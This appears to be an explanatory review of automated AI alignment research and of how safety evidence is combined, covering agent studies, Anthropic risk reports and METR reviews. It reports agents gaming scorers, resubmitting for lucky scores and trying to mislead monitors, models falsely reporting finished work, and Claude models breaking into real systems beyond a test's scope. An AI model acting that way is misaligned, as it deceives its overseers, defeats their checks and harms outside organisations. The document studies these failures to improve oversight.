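In the most ambitious test, Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that Anthropic was preparing for release. This early version had not received most of its alignment training. The best attempt used about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. But Sonnet 5 was directly trying to improve the same Petri ratings that were used to measure the result. Anthropic's full training also has to address far more than these ten failures.

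### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues recruited 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years and had published on at least one of the failures. The participants contributed 30 ideas on seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each. The researchers implemented each idea and scored it the same way as the agents' methods. On all seven failures, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and a team of agents took 6.4 hours on average to surpass it.

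Anthropic's announcement reports that, on deception, agents closed 85% of the gap and people closed 20%. However, the 85% is an average of the best method from each of several runs, while the 20% is an average of all six human ideas. The best human idea closed 68%, and the best method in the agents' main run closed 82%.

Even that comparison isn't fair, because the people never saw a score. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the ability check and scored above zero. A researcher who saw such a result might have fixed the idea by training more gently or changing some of the examples. The agents could make such changes repeatedly, since each attempt took about half an hour of training and five agents could make dozens of attempts in 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the problem and don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

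There is little sign that the agents' initial ideas were better than the human ones. On jailbreaks, the best human idea closed only 10% of the gap, yet the agents needed 14.5 hours to beat it. A fairer test would give people the same two days, processors and scores as the agents, or judge the agents only on their first attempt.

An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, excluding the processors used for training, while the researchers paid people $150 an hour. Agents are therefore a cheap way to find out which of many plausible methods works, even if people could have found the same methods.

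Human ideas also didn't help the agents much. In 30 runs that started from a human idea, agents did about as well as in 30 runs where they chose their own direction. This may be because the agents had already read the same literature as the people.

### How one method reduced deception

The agents' best method against deception started from consistency training, which Chua and colleagues described in 2024. The model answers a plain question and then learns to give the same answer when the question comes with pressure, such as the offer of a tip for saying what the user wants to hear.

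A model that learns to ignore extra text may also ignore a reasonable request about the format of its answer. To avoid this, the agent drew on several other papers. Work on sycophancy by Jerry Wei and colleagues suggested building training prompts from simple templates. Research on which instructions a model should obey suggested adding examples where it should follow the extra text. A 2021 paper had located factual knowledge in one type of layer, so the agent left those layers unchanged and trained only the attention layers, which control how the model relates different parts of a text.

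The agent's main addition was a set of matched pairs. In one example, the model has to continue a passage that gives Sydney as the capital of Australia. The training answer corrects the mistake and gives the model's own answer, Canberra. In the matching example, the passage names Canberra and the training answer continues it without a correction. The two examples are otherwise identical, so the model can't do well by contradicting every passage.

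This is a modest synthesis. Each part has a precedent, and the agent had to work out that the parts would fit together and that one would offset the side effects of another. The best human idea for addressing deception used the same central mechanism and also included examples of true statements as a control.

The agent modelled its formatting examples on IFEval, the instruction-following test that its method had to pass. The monitor approved this, but it is questionable because it comes close to practising for the test.

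Chen and colleagues didn't remove parts of this method one at a time, so each part's contribution is unknown. For sycophancy, they did test limiting the methods agents could use. With only ordinary fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers, agents closed at most 6.0% of the gap. Adding self-distillation, which trains the model to match the probabilities that a frozen copy of itself gives each next token, raised this to 18.7%. With no restrictions, the agents reached 26.4%. The agents' best method combined self-distillation with activation steering, which changes a model's internal state as it runs. It steered the frozen copy away from sycophancy and then trained the model to imitate that copy.

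The results suggest that the combination worked better than either ordinary fine-tuning or self-distillation alone. But the restrictions ruled out other techniques as well as steering, and each figure comes from a single run.

### Reading or repeated trials

Another set of ablations on sycophancy tested how much reading helped the agents. Agents without internet access closed 29.4% of the gap when they had the literature survey and 20.7% when they didn't. Agents with everything available closed 23.3%, compared with 17.1% when they couldn't read one another's results.

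At face value, the survey added nearly nine points and sharing results added about six. But the agents with everything did six points worse than those with the survey and no internet. Internet access is unlikely to have hurt them that much, so differences of this size could easily be chance. Removing the survey also doesn't remove what Claude learned about the literature in training.

Repeated trials probably account for more of the gain. A typical run reached about 80% of its final score in its first quarter, but that quarter could include 40 attempts. The agents also explored few ideas. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used one published approach, training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. The agents seem to have found a good family of methods by reading, then used repeated trials to find a version that worked.

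Many of the later trials may have been wasted. On deception, a mid-ranked method got a Petri rating of 5.4, no worse than the winner's 5.7. On prompt injection, the mid-ranked method had already improved by 6.2 points, compared with 6.6 for the winner.

To separate reading from trials, researchers could score each agent's first attempt, with and without the survey, over many runs.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

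In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked agents to find ways to train a strong model on a weaker model's labels, which are often wrong, so that the strong model outperforms the weaker one. This problem had no established solution. It imitates a situation people may eventually face, in which they have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are.

They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

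PGR = (s − w) / (c − w)

Here w is the weak teacher's accuracy, c is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels, and s is the strong model's accuracy after training on the weak teacher's labels. If the teacher scores 60% and the strong model could reach 80% with correct labels, a method that gets the strong model to 65% has a PGR of 0.25.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods to predict which chatbot reply people prefer. Their best score for performance gap recovered (PGR) was 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

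This comparison is fairer than the one with 28 researchers because the people could learn from their results, but it's still uneven. The agents worked for a total of 800 hours, while two people working eight hours a day for a week would have put in 112. The agents also started with the researchers' code, including their versions of the published methods.

One of the agents' methods, which achieved a PGR of 0.93, searched the strong model's internal activity for a pattern that separated better replies from worse ones. It then gave more weight to the teacher's labels that agreed with that pattern.

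The methods only partly transferred to other tasks. The best one also worked on maths and coding. Another worked on maths but failed on coding, because it relied on the strong model's initial guesses, which were much worse for code. The researchers then tried a method with a PGR of 0.78 on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training system. It improved the score by half a point, which was within the noise. They had tried only a simple way of getting the model's initial guesses, so a better version might work, but methods found on small models may not help large ones.

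The two studies reached different conclusions about whether people should set the agents' direction. Wen and colleagues found that agents made much faster progress when each began with a different, loosely defined direction. Chen and colleagues gave each of five agents a different human idea about jailbreaks and saw no benefit. Within about 20 methods, the agents' approaches were no more varied than those of agents that shared a single idea.

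### How the agents cheated

In the weak-to-strong study, agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and some worked out the right answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. On coding problems, agents ran the programs to see which were correct, so they didn't need the teacher or the strong model's judgement. They also tried many random seeds and kept the one that happened to score highest. Wen and colleagues hadn't predicted any of these tricks, and when they tried to block them, the agents found new ones. Repeated scoring on the same test may also have inflated the 0.97, so the successful transfer to other tasks is better evidence that the best method works.

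Chen and colleagues had stricter rules and still found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted the same method to try for a lucky score. In others, agents imitated a benchmark's format or tried to mislead the monitor. None of these became a winning method. The monitors may have missed other cheating, because they relied partly on agents writing about their plans in their reasoning, and an agent that hid its plans would be harder to catch.

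Even when an agent doesn't cheat, its score can be a poor guide to the quality of its research. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes an effort to classify how the Arcadia Impact alignment team's automated research runs fail. A run lasts about 16 hours and produces a couple of hundred findings, each scored on a hidden measure. The most useful way to judge a run so far has been to copy an agent's conversation partway through and ask the copy what it is working on.

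### Failures that nobody can measure yet

Safety work that has a reliable measure is a good candidate for automation. Wen and colleagues point out that working on well-defined problems takes researchers' time away from vaguer problems that need human judgement. *Can we safely automate alignment research* adds that automated researchers could test and improve methods for evaluating AI, which would make it easier to automate more of the research.

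Agents can only improve scores that exist, and some failures are too new to have a benchmark or too rare to show up in one. The benchmarks that Chen and colleagues used have about 200 examples on average. If a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in 200 is about 2%. An agent could double the rate of dangerous conversations without visibly changing the score, but a service with a million conversations a day would then have 200 dangerous ones a day instead of 100.

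Other failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days. The agents could make about 150 attempts because each took half an hour to train. If each attempt needed a three-day test, the same search would take 450 days of machine time. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment would then improve more slowly than general ability, which is easier to measure.

A model might also behave well only because it recognises a test. In the week-long runs, the researchers rejected models that showed more signs of this than the original did, but they looked for these signs in what the model wrote, so a model that recognised the test without mentioning it would have passed. They also didn't check whether the improvements survive further training on other tasks. Bowkis and colleagues also warn that automated alignment research could look convincing while containing errors nobody has noticed.

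Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict new failures from the failures of earlier models, and building a tool that turns a few examples of a new failure into a benchmark. The agents could then work on that failure as they did on deception, but somebody would still have to notice the first examples.

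## Combining evidence into a judgement that a model is safe

A model with all ten of those failures fixed could still be dangerous in a way nobody has tested. Before a developer releases a model, or gives it important work inside the company, somebody has to weigh everything known about it and judge how likely it is to be safe. This overall safety assessment can be a long report, a structured argument called a safety case, or one person's opinion.

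Evidence about a model's safety is also awkward to combine because it comes from experiments that measure quite different things, whereas trials of balance classes all measure falls.

### The evidence and how far it carries over

Behavioural tests put a model in a made-up situation, such as a company where it could quietly ruin an experiment, and record what it does. Anthropic's alignment researchers point out that such a test is informative only if a similar situation could arise in real use and the model would behave the same way there. The second condition may not hold, because models sometimes recognise tests. For their main case studies, the researchers chose transcripts in which the model never mentioned being tested, but they accept that this is far from enough to rule out subtler awareness.

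Studies of a model's internals don't depend on what it writes. For example, researchers can look for a pattern of internal activity that accompanies lying. To find it, they need examples where they already know whether the model is lying, and the lies that worry them most may produce a different pattern.

Researchers also deliberately train some models to misbehave and check whether their tests catch them. This measures how good the tests are if a model trained to misbehave resembles one that came to misbehave by accident.

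Each result therefore needs an argument about how far it carries over to the model in question, and that argument can matter more than the result. Suppose a company trains 20 saboteurs and its audit catches 18, so it misses 10%. The company initially gives its new model a 5% chance of being a saboteur, and the model passes the audit. If harmless models always pass, the chance falls to:

(0.05 × 0.1) / (0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95) = 0.5%

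Now suppose there is a 30% chance that an accidental saboteur would be so different from the trained ones that the audit would always miss it. The miss rate becomes 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 = 37%, and the new model's chance of being a saboteur falls only to 1.9%. Improving the audit until it caught all 20 trained saboteurs would lower this to 1.6%, while halving the 30% chance to 15% would lower it to 1.2%. But no experiment measures that 30% for the company, so somebody has to estimate it.

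### Measuring alignment through proxies

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis and colleagues consider what happens if agents take over more and more of this work, with each generation helping to assess the next. They argue that agents could leave a company wrongly confident that a dangerous model is safe, even if they don't try to sabotage the research or deceive anyone.

The proposed assessment is an estimate of the probability that the next model is not scheming, meaning covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. The estimate has to be calibrated as well as reassuring. If a company gives many models a 1% chance of scheming, about 1% of them should turn out to be scheming.

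The argument for combining evidence starts from the premise that nobody can directly measure the alignment of a very capable model. Doing so would mean giving it the chance to cause serious harm and seeing whether it did. Researchers therefore have to use proxies, such as honesty tests, and judge what the results imply about its alignment.

For current models this is only partly true, because some have misbehaved outside a simulation without causing a catastrophe. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' computer systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access.

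Even this direct evidence needed interpretation, because a model that breaks into a real system while believing it is a simulation might be reckless or merely misinformed. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real, and found no attempt at concealment. These models were probably not scheming by the definition that Bowkis and colleagues use, so a low estimate of scheming would have been accurate but would not have shown that they were safe.

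Proxies can also become unreliable once developers train on them. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that when companies report results on alignment benchmarks, it is hard to tell whether training only taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. The first premise seems sound for models so powerful that their mistakes could do too much harm for a company to rely on learning from them.

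### Shared errors

The second premise is that combining proxies takes judgement that is hard to check, mainly because the errors in different studies are related. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each giving some evidence that a model is not scheming. If all ten rely on the same theory of how agents behave, and that theory is wrong, they could all be misleading.

If ten tests for a dangerous trait each miss it 10% of the time, and the misses are independent, a model that has the trait passes all ten with probability 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion.

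Now suppose there is a 2% chance of a blind spot common to all ten tests. Perhaps they all assume that a model with a hidden plan will mention it in its written reasoning. If each test still misses 10% of dangerous models overall, it must miss about 8.2% when the blind spot is absent. The probability that n tests all miss is then:

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.082ⁿ

| Number of tests | All miss, if independent | All miss, with a shared blind spot |
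|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.05% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 2.00% |

With the blind spot, a dangerous model gets past all ten tests about 2% of the time, 200 million times as often as it would if the tests were independent. The last seven tests add almost nothing. An eleventh test that also missed 10% of dangerous models, but didn't share the blind spot, would cut the figure from 2% to 0.2%. This is a good reason to combine behavioural tests with studies of a model's internals, even if those studies are less accurate.

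A company would have trouble noticing the blind spot. If it affects 2% of dangerous models, and the company builds 20 dangerous models to try out its ten tests, there is a 67% chance that none of them passes all ten. The company would need about 149 such models to have a 95% chance of seeing this happen at least once. If the doubt is about a theory that covers all models, the company might never see the problem, because a wrong theory could also affect how it builds the trial models.

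Comparing the tests in pairs may not help either. Suppose tests A and B each miss half the time, independently, and test C misses exactly when A and B give the same result. Any two look unrelated, but all three miss together a quarter of the time instead of an eighth. Bowkis and colleagues warn about this kind of hidden dependence and add that the pattern can change suddenly. If a new model learned to interfere with its own training, all the studies that had assumed it couldn't would fail together.

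The history of science shows how bad expert judgement can be. Physicists in the 19th century widely accepted, without good evidence, that light travelled through a medium called the aether, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905 made them abandon the idea. Physics recovered because its mistakes eventually led to failed predictions. But an overly optimistic safety assessment might lead a company to release a dangerous model before anyone found the mistake.

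The four break-ins show that not every mistake of this kind would be fatal, so companies get some chances to learn. The main disagreement here is probably over whether they will get enough chances before models become much more dangerous.

### Whether agents' errors are harder to spot

People would also make errors in these assessments, but the third premise is that agents' errors are harder to spot than people's. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons for this.

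The first is that training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they don't. This is right, but it doesn't mean that more errors get through. Suppose agents make 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones. Reviewers then miss 8 obvious errors and 18 subtle ones, or 26 in total. If training eliminates the obvious errors, reviewers catch only 10% of what remains, but they miss 18 errors instead of 26. More errors get through only if training also turns obvious errors into subtle ones, for instance by teaching agents to present a failed experiment persuasively, or if reviewers become less careful because they rarely find anything.

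Another reason is that agents make mistakes people wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a test file "scheming_test.py", from which the model could infer what the test was for. A mistake like this is easy to prevent once somebody has seen it. But models can also recognise who wrote a text from faint clues, and a human reviewer wouldn't know how to check for those.

Agents' work is also likely to be more alike than people's. Human researchers may have similar educations, but copies of one model share the same weights and training. This similarity connects the third premise to the shared blind spot. Agents can also produce far more studies than people, which leaves reviewers less time for each one and makes the links between studies harder to trace.

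The last reason is that a solution for very advanced AI may depend on arguments no human can follow. This is speculative, but it would be the hardest of the five problems to fix.

Bowkis and colleagues cite two results as evidence that current models make serious errors. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing 29% of them. Researchers caught these cases, so the results show that agents often misreport their work, but not that the misreporting escapes notice. Claude Fable 5's faulty checker is better evidence that errors can escape notice. It reported every run complete when four planned runs were missing, and a reader of the finished paper would have had no sign of the problem.

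Human errors can also be hard to spot. In TheoPhysEval, physicists found mistakes in their own solutions only after a model gave a different answer. Nobody seems to have compared how many errors reviewers miss in similar safety research by people and by agents. Without that comparison, the third premise is plausible but unproven, and it is the weakest of the three. The first two also apply to human assessments, so they are reasons to doubt any confident assessment, whether a person or an agent wrote it.

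### Remedies and replies

If people can't reliably grade this kind of judgement, they can't train agents to make it simply by rewarding good answers. Bowkis and colleagues consider two alternatives.

One approach is to train agents on a related task that people can grade and hope the skill carries over. For example, an agent might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests and so get better at designing new ones. But if the existing tests are poor measures of honesty, the agent will learn to predict poor measures. Nobody can confirm that the skill carried over without grading the original task, and the difficulty of grading that task is the reason for training on a related one.

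The other is scalable oversight, a set of methods for helping people supervise work they couldn't judge unaided. Most of them break a question into easier parts. In a debate, for instance, two agents argue over a claim, and the judge only has to settle the step they disagree about. This suits a deductive argument, where one false step defeats the conclusion. But a safety assessment combines probabilities, and the mistake may be in how it combines them. A judge could correctly approve each of the ten tests in the example above and still accept the figure of one in ten billion.

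A more unusual proposal is to have an agent replace a large body of research with a few new studies, chosen so that another agent can predict the original conclusions from them. People would then have less to read and fewer connections to work out. But the new studies would be scored on how well they match the original conclusions, so an error shared across the original research would probably remain.

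Few direct replies to the paper seem to have been published. The main opposing view is that training models on an ever wider range of checkable tasks will also improve their judgement on tasks nobody can check. One argument for it is that models already write well, even though there is no test suite for good prose. This view predates the paper, and Bowkis and colleagues cite a February 2026 interview with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in connection with it.

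Bowkis and colleagues answer that people can usually recognise good writing, so human feedback was enough to teach it. That explains why writing is a poor example, but it doesn't show that judgement fails to carry over. They suggest an experiment that could help settle this, in which agents work on research problems that were solved after the agents' training ended, and researchers see which kinds of practice improve their conclusions.

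Agents have already reduced several known alignment failures, which could be a second reply to the paper's argument. But those failures had benchmarks, and the argument is about what a benchmark score implies about everything the benchmark doesn't measure.

### Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic has published assessments of this kind since October 2025. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), judged that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misaligned actions by the company's models would contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, raised the rating to "low". It covers the company's models as of 15 July, chiefly Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model, Model 2. The misalignment section considers eight routes to catastrophe, such as a model undermining safety research, planting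 hidden flaws in code, or copying itself out of the company's control.

One of its main claims is that the models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects all their behaviour and has gone unnoticed. Four separate arguments support it.

| Source of evidence | How likely it makes unnoticed, pervasive misalignment |
|---|---|
| Experience with earlier Claude models | Unlikely |
| Experiments with training designed to produce misaligned models | Somewhat unlikely |
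| The way the company trained the current models | Somewhat unlikely |
| Tests of the current models' alignment | Unlikely |

None of the four arguments alone is enough to support a judgement of "very unlikely", so the conclusion depends on how they combine. With invented figures of 10% for "unlikely" and 25% for "somewhat unlikely", each starting from even odds, the four arguments give odds of 1 to 9, 1 to 3, 1 to 3 and 1 to 9. If the arguments are independent, the odds multiply to 1 to 729, a probability of about 0.14%, but if they all depend on the same assumption and amount to one argument, the probability stays at about 10%.

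The arguments all assume the report's first claim, that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to evade the company's oversight on purpose. If that is wrong, the good record of earlier models and good results on the current tests prove little. Anthropic lists this possibility first among the assessment's limitations, along with the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes. The report also includes a review by Claude, which may catch mistakes but could easily share the blind spots of the models it is reviewing.

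### Where METR agreed

In October, three METR researchers reviewed this section (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Their best guess agreed with the report that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards or its success in aligning the models.

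Limited capability is a temporary reason for confidence that a model is safe. If a model is safe mostly because it is too weak to cause harm, each improvement in capability weakens the argument, and the next model needs a new assessment. A company that has instead shown that its training produces aligned models can expect some of that evidence to apply to the next one.

Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Some examples that Anthropic included in the internal version but withheld from the public one made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. So even if every sentence in the public version was true, someone who read only that version would have had too favourable a picture of the monitoring.

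The three researchers describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal report, without the data behind it. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, though it did neither. The researchers agreed that the risk was low, but they were judging the company's evidence as the company presented it, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

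METR (2026) had raised a similar concern earlier in the year, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage. Its main disagreement was over how sensitive the alignment tests were, because the tests had missed some minor misbehaviour and the model might have recognised that it was being tested. METR could also draw on its own measurements of the model, including early results from unreleased tests.

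Evaluators still need judgement when they have fuller access. Anthropic supplied extensive private data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the July models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Anthropic had concluded that they hadn't. Both organisations had seen much of the same evidence, and neither could identify a measurement that would settle the question.

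The reviews have had some effect. In May, METR (2026) found that the February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR then published an updated review that anticipated changes to the report.

### Going back to the raw data

The evidence in an assessment is summarised many times before the conclusion is written, so anyone checking it should be able to trace a claim back to the original transcripts or measurements. Anthropic's search for the four break-ins is an example of what such checking can find.

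In July the company used agents to search about 141,000 transcripts of security tests that might have had internet access, and reported three incidents. In August, while collecting files to share with METR, staff found transcripts that the search had missed. These contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The July announcement had accurately summarised the search, so rereading it could not have revealed the missing incident.

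Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others as serious.

The search found all four known incidents again, which is encouraging, but four is a small test. A search that caught only half of such incidents would find all four about 6% of the time, so a very poor search is unlikely. But one that caught 80% would find all four about 41% of the time, so the search could still be missing one incident in five. The company also knew about these four when it designed the search, so they may have been easier to find than unknown ones. Claude was also reviewing the behaviour of other Claude models, which is another possible shared blind spot.

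Outsiders can rarely trace a claim back to its evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. METR could state its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence removed. It also disclosed that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other researchers would want to examine it for themselves.

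Cotra, who works at METR, argues that companies' claims about safety are too imprecise for anyone to verify cleanly. On this view, outside investigators should focus on producing new evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that readers can reach their own conclusions and judge the investigators' work. Scientists outside the companies also have less to gain from moving fast.

Cotra acknowledges that full publication has drawbacks, including exposing trade secrets. METR's own report on an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing site Hugging Face described its methods but left out its prompts and code, so another team couldn't have repeated the analysis exactly.

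### Repeating the work independently

Tracing a claim to its data won't help if the data came from a flawed test. To catch the flaw, somebody else has to run their own test, preferably with different methods.

The UK's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and deliberately left internet access on, its normal practice at the time. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. The institute published its findings on 4 August. Anthropic had not yet examined the transcripts when it completed its August risk report, so the report's assessment of Mythos 5 left out some of the most relevant evidence about the model.

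If the true rate of a problem is 9 in 43 runs, a team that runs the same test three times has about a 50% chance of never seeing it. A single clean replication is therefore weak evidence that a problem is absent.

Anthropic published its own analysis in October alongside an independent report on the same incident. Two teams reading the same transcripts can catch each other's errors of interpretation. This is a weaker check than a new experiment, because both teams depend on the same test and so can't detect a flaw in it.

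The value of replication also depends on how independent the replicators are. If two companies both use Claude to write their tests and grade the results, the second company's agreement adds less evidence than it seems to. The shared-error table shows roughly how quickly the value of further agreement declines.

### Planting errors

Neither of these checks measures how good the reviewers are. One way to measure this is to give them work that contains deliberate errors and count how many they catch. Bowkis and colleagues propose doing this for a whole body of alignment research, to learn which kinds of error get through and which kinds of review catch them. One team would have an agent hide errors in a set of papers, and another team, with help from agents, would look for them.

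No one seems to have published results from a test on a complete safety assessment, but researchers have tried smaller versions. According to Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Alignment Science Blog*, Anthropic tested in January whether its pre-release checks could catch models trained to sabotage the company overtly. Judging by the study's title, *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, they could. A saboteur that tried to hide would be a harder test.

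Evidence from other fields is less reassuring. The best models in SciCoQA found fewer than half of the known mismatches between real papers and their code. OpenScientist detected that something was wrong with the shuffled data but drew the wrong conclusion and recommended looking for a signal in it.

Planted errors can also help estimate how many real ones remain. Suppose a team hides 20 errors in a safety report, and reviewers catch 16 of them along with 8 real errors. If the reviewers catch real errors at the same 80% rate, the report had 8 / 0.8 = 10 real errors, and 2 remain.

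This assumes that real errors are as easy to find as planted ones. If the reviewers catch only 40% of the real errors, there were 20, and 12 are left. The lower rate seems a serious possibility because, as Bowkis and colleagues argue in support of their third premise, the errors left in an agent's work tend to be ones that reviewers have already missed.

Testers could make the estimate more realistic by planting errors that once got past real reviewers. For example, they could base one on the July search for security incidents by removing one set of transcripts from the evidence and leaving the report's count unchanged. They could then see whether any reviewer asks how the company knew it had searched everything.
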